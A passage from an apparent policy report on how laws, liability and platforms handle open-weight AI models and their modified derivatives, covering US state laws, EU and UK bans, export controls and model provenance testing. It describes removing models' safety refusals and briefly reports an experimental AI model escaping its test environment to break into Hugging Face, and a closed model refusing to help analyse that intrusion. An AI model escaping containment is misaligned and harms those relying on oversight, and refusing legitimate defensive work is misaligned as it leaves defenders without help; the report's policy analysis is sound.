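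The first objection is harder to dismiss because no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. A developer whose model could help someone cause mass casualties would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care over derivatives, so the safe course would have been to keep the weights private. Critics said this effectively banned open models. Defenders saw keeping such a model's weights private as the purpose of the bill, since a model that dangerous should not be public.

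Newsom instead said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Stable Diffusion supports that concern, because it cost far too little to train for SB 1047 to have covered it.

### Later American rules

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and drops the duty of care. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to publish information about each new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation.

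SB 53 counts publishing weights as deployment, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. An open release therefore requires the same disclosures as a closed one. But the law doesn't hold the developer responsible for what modifiers do later, and the security measures in the developer's framework only have to protect unreleased weights.

SB 53 is ambiguous about when a modifier becomes a frontier developer. The compute that counts towards its threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. If modifiers must count the base model's original run, anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model, however slightly, becomes a frontier developer. If they count only their own training, hardly any will qualify. The second reading better fits the law's focus on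 large companies.

The threshold may also miss the strongest open models. Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times as many as Apertus was trained on, unless it also used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. A model can evidently trail the best closed models by only a few months without using the amount of compute by which SB 53 defines a frontier model.

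New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some distilled models, which the other laws do not. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The student model in the earlier example, which took less than $1,000 of chip time, would have fallen far below that threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

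The federal government briefly regulated weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The threshold was again 10^26 FLOP. Published weights were exempt because the department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. The rule also didn't cover derivatives that their modifiers published. A company could therefore publish its weights without a licence but might need one to send them privately to a foreign customer. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

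Federal policy has since relied on voluntary promises. President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' list includes four of the ten leading developers of open models, but not Amazon or any of the Chinese companies in that group. The promises apply only to the companies that made them, so others who modify those companies' models don't inherit them. SpaceX is also a modifier, because it owns Cursor.

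### Laws against harmful tools

A law can also target a specific harm by covering anyone who makes or supplies a tool for it, regardless of compute. Britain chose this approach for child sexual abuse imagery. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

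This wording covers someone who trains an adapter for this purpose at home, even though the training takes very little compute, and someone who only downloads the adapter. The developer of the underlying general image model commits no offence under this wording, because it did not make the model for that purpose.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps applies further up the supply chain. It forbids anyone to supply or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generates child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's original Omnibus proposal did not include it, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the negotiating positions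 that the Council and Parliament adopted in 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The introduction to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that the ban applies to suppliers of systems intended to produce such images, and to suppliers of systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. A company that releases a general image generator with no protection could therefore break the law even if it doesn't want anyone to abuse it. Acceptable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs.

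For open models, the division of duties depends largely on how hard the safeguards must be to defeat. The supplier must allow for foreseeable ways to get around them "without significant technical modification". Deleting a line of code to switch off a filter, as users of Stable Diffusion could, is presumably not significant. Training a new adapter might be, even though it is common. If it is, responsibility falls on whoever made or supplied the adapter, provided the original developer took reasonable precautions. When people get around the safeguards after release, the supplier must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. The text gives open-source releases as an example, apparently because their developers cannot recall copies.

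Two limits could weaken the ban's effect on derivatives. First, it applies to AI systems, and a file of adapter weights may not count as one until somebody builds it into an app, though the mention of open-source releases suggests that at least some published models do count. Second, the Act exempts people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026). Someone at home who makes such images of a classmate would generally have to be prosecuted under national criminal law instead.

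Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but these sites are the ban's easiest targets because each has a public address and an operator who can shut it down.

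## Should rules target developers, modifiers or distributors?

Someone can remove the refusals from a powerful model using far less compute than the EU's one-third threshold or its American equivalents. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare three ways to address this gap. They assume that governments will regulate original developers anyway, and ask what else the law should do about modifiers. They count people who only connect a model to new tools or write software around it as modifiers too.

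Rules could make original developers limit the harm that modification can do. A developer might have to test how changes could make its model more dangerous, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, block fine-tuning above a set amount of compute, or leave a safety margin for likely changes. Such rules would cover few companies, and some already do these things. But a regulator could not act directly against a modifier, and a company might evade a ban on certain training data by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning.

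A government could also regulate modifiers. It could require them to register, update the documentation, test the modified model, repair its safeguards and report incidents. The regulator could then act against whoever made a dangerous change, and honest modifiers would know their legal duties. The drawback is that there are so many modifiers. Some small firms would stop modifying models, others would ignore the rules, and there might not be enough specialists to do the safety work properly.

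The lightest approach adds no new duties and relies on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them. Tort law can cover harms that legislators didn't predict, but it works only after the damage is done. Many modifiers may never read the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend all three, in stages. Governments should issue guidance now, and any law for original developers should make them consider how others might modify their models. Duties on modifiers should wait until there is evidence that modified models cause enough harm despite the other measures. For that case they sketch a test with three questions:

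1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If it doesn't, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way?
3. Did the modifier have some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer?

Modifiers would have to register if the answer is yes to question 1 and to either of the other two. They would also have to show that the risk is still acceptable or that they have contained it.

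This test would cover someone who removes a regulated model's refusals, however little compute that takes. It would usually miss a modifier whose ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident. It might also miss someone who turns a pretrained-only model into an unrestricted assistant, because such a model has few safeguards to alter. If the law regulates only very large models, question 1 excludes most image generators, for which the evidence of harm is strongest. Britain's planned offence for child-abuse image generators would fill part of that gap.

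### Medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Williams and colleagues look to other industries for precedents. A company that makes a generic medicine must show that its product is equivalent to the original. In the EU and UK, a company can make small changes to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator but needs prior approval for major ones. In aviation, a firm that wants to fit new wing tips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers their effect on the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may need certification as a new aircraft.

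Both systems start from an original that a regulator has approved, but no regulator approves base models. They also cover modifiers who need a factory or a hangar, whereas someone modifying a model may need only a rented chip and a username.

Rules for chemicals put more of the burden on the supplier. Under EU law, anyone who sells ingredients for explosives must check that the buyer has a legitimate use for them and report suspicious purchases. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API could do the same, but a company that publishes weights has no buyers to check.

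EU food law takes a more practical approach, requiring food businesses to record who supplied each product and which business they sold it to, so that inspectors can trace contamination in both directions. A platform could easily make uploaders name the model theirs was derived from, but keeping a list of everyone who received a model would be impossible.

### The original developer

Original developers are few, and they have the money and specialists that testing requires. They also control the weights before release, after which nobody can make them private again. A precaution taken before release covers every derivative, including those that nobody will ever trace.

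It is reasonable to require developers to test for cheap, well-known changes to their models, despite the usual objection that they cannot foresee every change. They can expect people to remove a model's refusals, for example, because people have already done it to thousands of models. A duty to foresee everything would be unreasonable, because no developer can test every combination of the techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools, let alone techniques that people invent later. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others in which most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

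A second objection is that developers would be held responsible for other people's acts. Whether they would be depends on what the law demands. A developer can meet a duty to test the model with its refusals removed and act on the result. A duty to pay for all misuse would face the objection that critics raised against SB 1047. Several of the measures above, such as vetting customers, blocking fine-tuning and watching for forbidden changes, require the model to stay on the developer's servers. Williams and colleagues concede that many of their proposed duties are impractical for open models. A law that required these measures of every developer would in effect ban open weights.

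In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models would push people towards providers and channels that are harder to supervise, and that countries without large data centres would lose one of their few routes to advanced AI that they can run themselves. Gomes's evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. This shows that people evade restrictions on AI hardware, but it is weak evidence about models that a developer never releases, because nobody could circulate copies unless someone stole the weights.

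### The modifier

A modifier chooses the change, usually knows its purpose and can test the result. Someone who has the weights can also find and repair problems better than someone who fine-tunes a closed model through an API. But modifiers often lack knowledge of the base model. If its developer keeps the training data and safety methods secret, modifiers may not know what their own training could undo.

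A duty on everyone who modifies a model would cover a huge number of harmless hobby projects. A duty only on those who deliberately remove safeguards would cover far fewer people, since 10a Labs found only about a thousand accounts doing this. A regulator could write to all of them, but most are identified only by a username, and anyone who loses an account can open another. The duty would work best on companies and well-known modifiers with a reputation or a business to protect. Though few, they have a wide influence, as the many applications built on Dolphin show.

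The law would also need a better trigger than compute. Williams and colleagues list fifteen criteria, including compute, and these are some of the alternatives, along with the purpose test that some platforms and criminal laws use:

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the change | Tools made or marketed for abuse | General uncensored models, and tools with innocent descriptions |
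| Alteration of safeguards | Deliberate removal of refusals | Gains in dangerous skills |
| Type of training data | Fine-tuning on, for example, weapons-related biology | Merging, and other changes that use no new data |
| Effect on the model | New dangerous abilities, or a large loss of refusals for any reason | Little in principle, but someone must test each modified model |
| Size of the modifier | Companies that can afford to comply | Hobbyists |

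Purpose is the easiest criterion to apply when uploaders advertise it. But 10a Labs describes a developer who built hacking and malware tools on an existing Dolphin model using only instructions and software, so the harmful purpose appeared only after the modifier had finished work on the model.

A rule based on a modification's effect would come closest to targeting what matters, because it would also cover accidental damage. But the modifier can measure the effect only after making the change, and testing for biological or cyber skills costs much more than counting refusals. One workable compromise would be to require a refusal test from anyone who publishes a derivative of a powerful model, and further tests only if the derivative does much worse on it than its parent model.

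### Redistributors and hosts

Rules could also target redistributors, or hosts such as Hugging Face. Three redistributors made over half of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data, so rules for a few accounts could affect more of the supply than rules for a thousand modifiers.

Convenience also seems to affect how many people use these models. 10a Labs found that new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the release of the tool that automated the removal of safeguards, and it coincided with improvements to Ollama, which downloads and runs a model with a single command. The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the rise, but if ease of use is the reason, a host could reduce casual use by making uncensored models harder to find, even though copies would survive elsewhere.

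The main argument against relying on hosts is that when a rule binds one host, users may just copy the files to another. When Civitai, the image-model site, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users organised on Discord to save the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they then uploaded them to Hugging Face. Closing the biggest redistributors' accounts would also hurt people who rely on them for ordinary models.

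### What the platforms prohibit and remove

Hugging Face has developed its rules in response to individual cases. In 2022, when Yannic Kilcher uploaded a version of GPT-J trained on 4chan posts, the company had no content policy for such a model. It switched off the model's web demo and one-click deployment, and later blocked downloads.

Hugging Face now bans sexual content that involves minors or people who have not consented. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the rules as of August 2026, uploaders must also take appropriate steps beforehand to minimise the risk of people using their files to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can delete files and suspend accounts.

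That duty on uploaders followed a warning from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which told Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the platform to make child abuse material. The company changed its terms for account holders everywhere, and it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to enforce them. Guidance in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) lists further duties for "model distribution platforms", such as providing reporting tools and working to deter people from storing this material. In principle, a regulator can therefore reach thousands of anonymous uploaders through one company.

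The rules on hacking are harder to apply. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that it was meant for either purpose. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". More than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" were on the platform in July. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models with similar descriptions were still there in November, and the company did not explain why it had treated them differently.

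GitHub also judges projects by their purpose. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy bans projects that encourage people to make child abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed. Ollama evidently has no general ban on uncensored models, because its own library offers the Dolphin family. Civitai has a stricter rule that bans models of real people, which it adopted because payment processors threatened its income, not because a regulator required it.

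Hosts have much more control over a model when they run it than when they only store it. Hugging Face does both. Its "Spaces" are demos that anyone can use in a web browser, and many run on the company's own hardware. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, used an AI model to read the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for forbidden content, and none checked the requests. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models produced a topless version of a computer-generated person in response to one plain request.

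The researchers also put up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and collected 1,081 different requests in a week. They classed 73% as sexual, and 6.7% of those targeted a child. They consider 73% a minimum because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, since people who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again. A host could filter these requests much as the provider of a closed model does. The European Commission told MLex that it was examining the findings, and pointed to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act generally protects hosts from liability for illegal files they don't know about, but requires them to act once they do.

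### Who caused the harm?

Suppose a criminal uses an uncensored version of Heron Chat to defraud someone. The victim can sue the criminal if the criminal can be found. To win against the company behind Heron, the victim would have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss, even though a modifier removed the safeguards and the criminal committed the fraud.

Two New York cases about machines show how a court might approach the first of those acts. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine, which then injured a worker's hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the employer had substantially modified a machine that was safe when it left the factory. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder,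 which then injured a teenage employee. The same court decided that a manufacturer that can foresee people removing a guard may still have to warn them of the danger.

For Heron, the first case favours the company, and the second would make it liable at most for failing to warn. A warning can protect a worker using a grinder, but it wouldn't protect a fraud victim who has never heard of Heron, and a criminal would ignore it. The victim would have a stronger argument that Heron was never safe to publish, because everyone in the field knows how easily its refusals can be removed. Some other American states put more weight on whether the manufacturer could foresee the modification, which would help that argument.

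A developer is also harder to hold liable when someone else used the model to commit a crime. Courts often treat a deliberate crime by another person as breaking the link between a careless act and the harm, unless the risk of that crime was what made the act careless. The developer could also argue that the criminal would otherwise have used another open model. This is a legal version of the marginal-risk argument, and if a dozen similar models exist, every developer can make it.

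Proof is difficult too. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open model themselves can leave out or strip marks that identify its output, so a victim may never learn which model the criminal used. Williams and colleagues suggest that legislators could presume a developer responsible until it proves otherwise. They also raise the possibility of new tort rules for AI supply chains. A presumption would help when evidence is missing about how a known model works, but not when nobody knows which model was used.

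The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles some of these questions for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Victims must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover most hobbyists' uploads. Gomes similarly argues that liability in general gives businesses a reason to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

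### Responsibility and control

Rules could sensibly start by making each party answer for what it controls. The original developer controls the training and the decision to publish, the modifier controls the changes it makes, the host controls its pages and servers, and an application's operator controls who gets an account. Nobody would then be required to do the impossible, such as deleting copies that other people have already downloaded.

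Taken too literally, however, the principle would reward developers for giving up control. A company can't control dangerous weights after it publishes them, but it could when it chose to publish, and its responsibility should depend on what it knew then. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, went further than the principle does and told the owner of a Space that they were responsible for keeping it within the law even though they might not control how people used it. That is fair for a service that its owner can still switch off or filter.

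Control over a model is also of little use to someone who knows nothing about it. A redistributor whose software automatically converts thousands of models could refuse any of them but may not have looked at any. The law could require such redistributors to check for obvious warning signs, like a name that advertises malware, without expecting them to test every model.

### Two cases

In the first case, a hobbyist known only by a username removes the refusals from Heron Chat and publishes the modified model. Two redistributors then compress it. In the second, volunteers who met on a chat server train a model called Plover on donated computers. They have no company, foundation or bank account, and they publish Plover from a shared account. Someone then fine-tunes it to write scam messages.

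| Rule | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on the original developer | The company must test Heron without its refusals; if it did so properly, it has done its part | There is no organisation to hold the duty |
| Duty on the modifier | Falls on a username; the redistributors altered nothing, so they have no duty | Falls on a username, or on nobody if the law does not regulate Plover |
| Guidance and tort law | The company blames the hobbyist, whom the victim cannot find | The victim would have to find and sue individual volunteers |
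| Duty on the host | The host removes what people report, but other copies remain | The same, and the host may be the only organisation involved |

Even with all four rules in force, only the criminal could be held responsible for harm done with Heron if the company tested it carefully, the host acted promptly and the hobbyist stayed anonymous. That may be acceptable, since the law allows similar outcomes for many useful products that criminals misuse, provided the remaining risk was low enough to justify selling them. It would not be acceptable for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, and only the duty on the original developer applies early enough to prevent the harm.

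Plover's volunteers may still be legally liable even though they never formed an organisation. In 2022 an American financial regulator sued Ooki DAO, a trading platform whose members ran it by voting with digital tokens, and delivered the court papers through the help chat on its website. The court treated the group as an association that could be sued and in 2023 ordered it to pay a penalty of more than $600,000. But Ooki DAO ran a business with customers and fees. A court would find it harder to decide which of Plover's volunteers was careless if one cleaned the data, another lent a computer and a third uploaded the model.

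A company that builds Plover into a product and sells that product in the EU is liable for defects in all of it, including the free part. The gap in liability is therefore widest when someone runs Plover privately.

A host could narrow the gap by refusing to publish models above a certain capability unless a named person or organisation agrees to receive complaints and correct the documentation. Free-software projects already join foundations that handle such matters for them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, recognises these foundations as "open-source software stewards", gives them lighter duties than manufacturers and exempts them from fines. Plover's volunteers could look for such a steward, but a group that wanted to avoid all responsibility could still release its model through BitTorrent, which has no host to enforce this condition.

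## What if the original developer is beyond a regulator's reach?

A country can enforce duties on an original developer only if the company has some presence there, such as an office, assets or customers. Suppose the company behind Heron is based in a country that requires no safety tests, and does no business anywhere else. A foreign regulator can order it to test Heron with its refusals removed, but the company can ignore the order. People in the regulator's country can still download the weights, fine-tune them and republish the result. In 10a Labs' data, 38% of the uncensored repositories descend from Chinese base models, so a testing duty that bound only American developers would not have affected them.

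The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that place models on the EU market, but the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there. A government in this position can regulate the people within its borders who host or use the model, restrict the developer's access to the chips it needs for its next model, or negotiate with the government that has power over the developer.

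### Washington's debate over Kimi K3

The United States faced this problem in July 2026. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American ones. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denied.

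Some officials had wanted restrictions for a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that the administration considered four measures in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations;
- a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models;
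- an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 revived the proposals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. Officials also floated banning Chinese models from government systems and declaring an emergency to restrict commercial transactions. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure were already having the same effect as a ban, but more slowly.

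Supporters of restrictions worried about backdoors and weak security as well as distillation. Dean Ball of OpenAI also argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models, because a company may not recover its training costs if anyone can run an equivalent for the price of the computing. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball's argument misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread.

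Opponents of a ban published two letters within a week of each other. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the first, on 22 July. The letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, according to JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council. The signatories warned that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept access to every model.

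The second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), came out on 24 July with more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia and Meta. It does not mention China. It concedes that modified versions of open models "are difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

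An incident that summer supported the point about defence. An experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, the model mistook the request for a hacking attempt and refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, on its own servers. The Commerce Department had put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025, so the episode also shows that a listing does little to stop Americans from using weights that are already public.

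Many of the signatories had money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and DoorDash was using a Chinese model in its systems. SpaceX, another signatory, owns Cursor, whose coding model is built on Kimi. Anthropic and OpenAI, on the other side, also had commercial interests, since cheap Chinese models put pressure on their prices. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight* cites a *New York Times* report that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI had signed the second letter. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

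Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights, but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Just Security supports the tests. It rejects the focus on distillation because a company that believes a foreign rival has stolen its intellectual property can already ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports of the product. It proposes that any model, American or Chinese, must pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before companies can offer it in the United States. China already screens AI models before developers may offer them to the Chinese public, though mainly for political content.

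Such a rule could stop American hosts from serving an untested model, but people could still download the weights from a foreign site. Passing the test would also be little evidence that the model is safe unless the testers had also tested it with its refusals removed.

The *Times* also reported that the White House preferred targeted bans on particular models to a general one. The clearest federal restriction since then, the Department of Homeland Security's October order on DeepSeek, is narrower still and applies to federal civilian procurement. Amazon was still comparing its own model with Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. The case against a ban has weakened somewhat because Meta and Amazon have released large open models since July, when Axios wrote that American alternatives were limited at best.

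### Why export controls work better on services and chips

A month before Kimi K3, the US government showed how export controls can work on a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR), this was the first time export controls had applied to a frontier model itself and not just to the chips behind it. The government later lifted the controls.

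The order was crude, but it worked immediately because Anthropic ran the service. The same kind of order to Moonshot after 27 July would not have stopped people from using the copies of Kimi K3 they already had.

American law is also poorly suited to restricting these downloads. Export controls restrict what leaves a country, but an American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it. American export rules generally exempt published software, and the 2025 rule on model weights made the same exception. An emergency declaration could restrict imports, but the statute behind it exempts "informational materials". Two federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on the video app TikTok, and a company wanting to keep using Chinese weights could try the same argument.

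A government could instead require its own developers to obtain a licence before they publish. Just Security's essay on software export bans argues that such controls would end open access, because developers would have to check each user's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse. Both objections hold for licences that cover particular recipients. A rule that forbade publishing the most dangerous models would not require developers to check users, but it would amount to a ban on releasing those models openly.

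Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that a few companies make, although smugglers get some through. Restricting chips can slow a foreign developer's next model, but it doesn't affect weights that are already public. The restrictions may even have encouraged open release. The Jamestown Foundation says China can't match American computing hardware, so it compensates by publishing models and letting developers around the world improve them.

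A government can also regulate hosting companies. A rule for American hosts would affect most American users of a model as large as Kimi K3, but not people who run small uncensored models on their laptops.

### When is a derivative still Chinese?

Any ban on Chinese models would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. The October order on DeepSeek also left it unclear whether fine-tuned and distilled versions were covered.

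US customs law generally treats a physical product made from foreign materials as coming from the country where someone last turned it into a new article with a different name, character or use. By analogy, a compressed copy of Kimi K2.5 would still be Chinese, but Cursor's Composer 2 might be American, because Cursor gave it a new name and a specialised purpose, and reportedly did most of the training.

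But whether this is the right answer depends on the reason for the ban, since a single definition of "Chinese model" can't serve every purpose. If the government fears a backdoor, it should count Composer 2 as Chinese as long as one could have survived Cursor's training. If it wants to keep American money from Chinese companies, payment matters more than the origin of the weights, and Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen. If it objects to distillation, the ban would have to cover any model trained on improperly obtained outputs, including American ones.

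Regulation is also harder when a model is hosted abroad. If a French company fine-tunes Kimi and sells access to it, an American customer receives only text. The weights never enter the United States, so a US ban on possessing or hosting them would not apply. A ban on using them would, but the customer may not know which base model the company used.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

The simplest evidence of a model's lineage is the uploader's declaration in the model card, but uploaders can easily omit or falsify it. Configuration files, the tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) and stray model names in a product's traffic can supply some of the missing information, as references to Kimi did for Composer 2. Asking a model what it is doesn't work well, because models trained on web text often repeat another model's name.

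Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence. An investigator can treat each model's weights as one very long list of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of entries in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lists' lengths as vectors. Identical models score 1. Two unrelated random lists of n numbers typically score within about 1/√n of zero, or about 0.00003 for a billion weights.

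Heavy fine-tuning and merging weaken the evidence of a model's origin but don't erase it. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a tenth of their original magnitude, in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned weights is 1/√(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995. Even a change as large as the original weights leaves it at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. An equal merge of two unrelated models of similar magnitude also has a similarity of about 0.71 to each parent, and a parent that contributed only 10% of the merge still has a similarity of about 0.11 to the result.

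Independently trained models can share some patterns. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen. Huawei denied it. A correlation like this is weak evidence until the investigator has run the same comparison on many pairs of models known to be unrelated.

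Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder the units within a layer, along with their connections. The model behaves exactly as before, but the entries in the two lists no longer match, so the simple similarity score drops sharply. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) got around this by first matching units that respond to inputs in the same way. Their basic tests, which assume that nobody has tried to disguise the model, correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. The matching method also identified which parts of Llama 3.1 Meta had used as the starting point for a smaller model, and it still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch.

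An investigator who can't get a product's weights has to rely on its outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether two models given the same prompts agreed on the next token more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged were truly parent and derivative, and it found 80–90% of the derivatives. That is accurate enough for deciding which products to investigate but not for imposing a penalty, since between 50 and 100 of every 1,000 accusations would be false. The largest models in the test had 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may not be the same for a model with trillions.

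Investigators can't detect distillation by comparing two models' weights. They can compare outputs to see whether the models answer alike, but they can't easily tell why. One model may have been distilled from the other, both may have been trained on a third model's outputs, or both may have been trained on the same web pages. To prove distillation, an investigator would do better with the teacher model's API logs, which show who requested millions of answers.

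Original developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a particular odd reply to a secret phrase. Later fine-tuning or merging may remove the fingerprint, and a foreign developer has little reason to help enforce a ban on its own models.

### China's draft export controls

China's government has power over Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in 2026 it considered using that power. Reuters first reported on 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models (FDD, *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

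On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation of how the rules would apply.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Using or sharing technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
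| Releasing a restricted AI technology as open source | Licence required, but close to automatic |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence required; automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| Selling access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Exporting a prohibited technology, such as AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Forbidden |

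The draft therefore takes the opposite approach to the American order of June, which restricted access to a hosted service. China would leave hosted services alone and control the transfer of the technology itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that this would let companies such as DeepSeek keep expanding abroad while giving the government more oversight.

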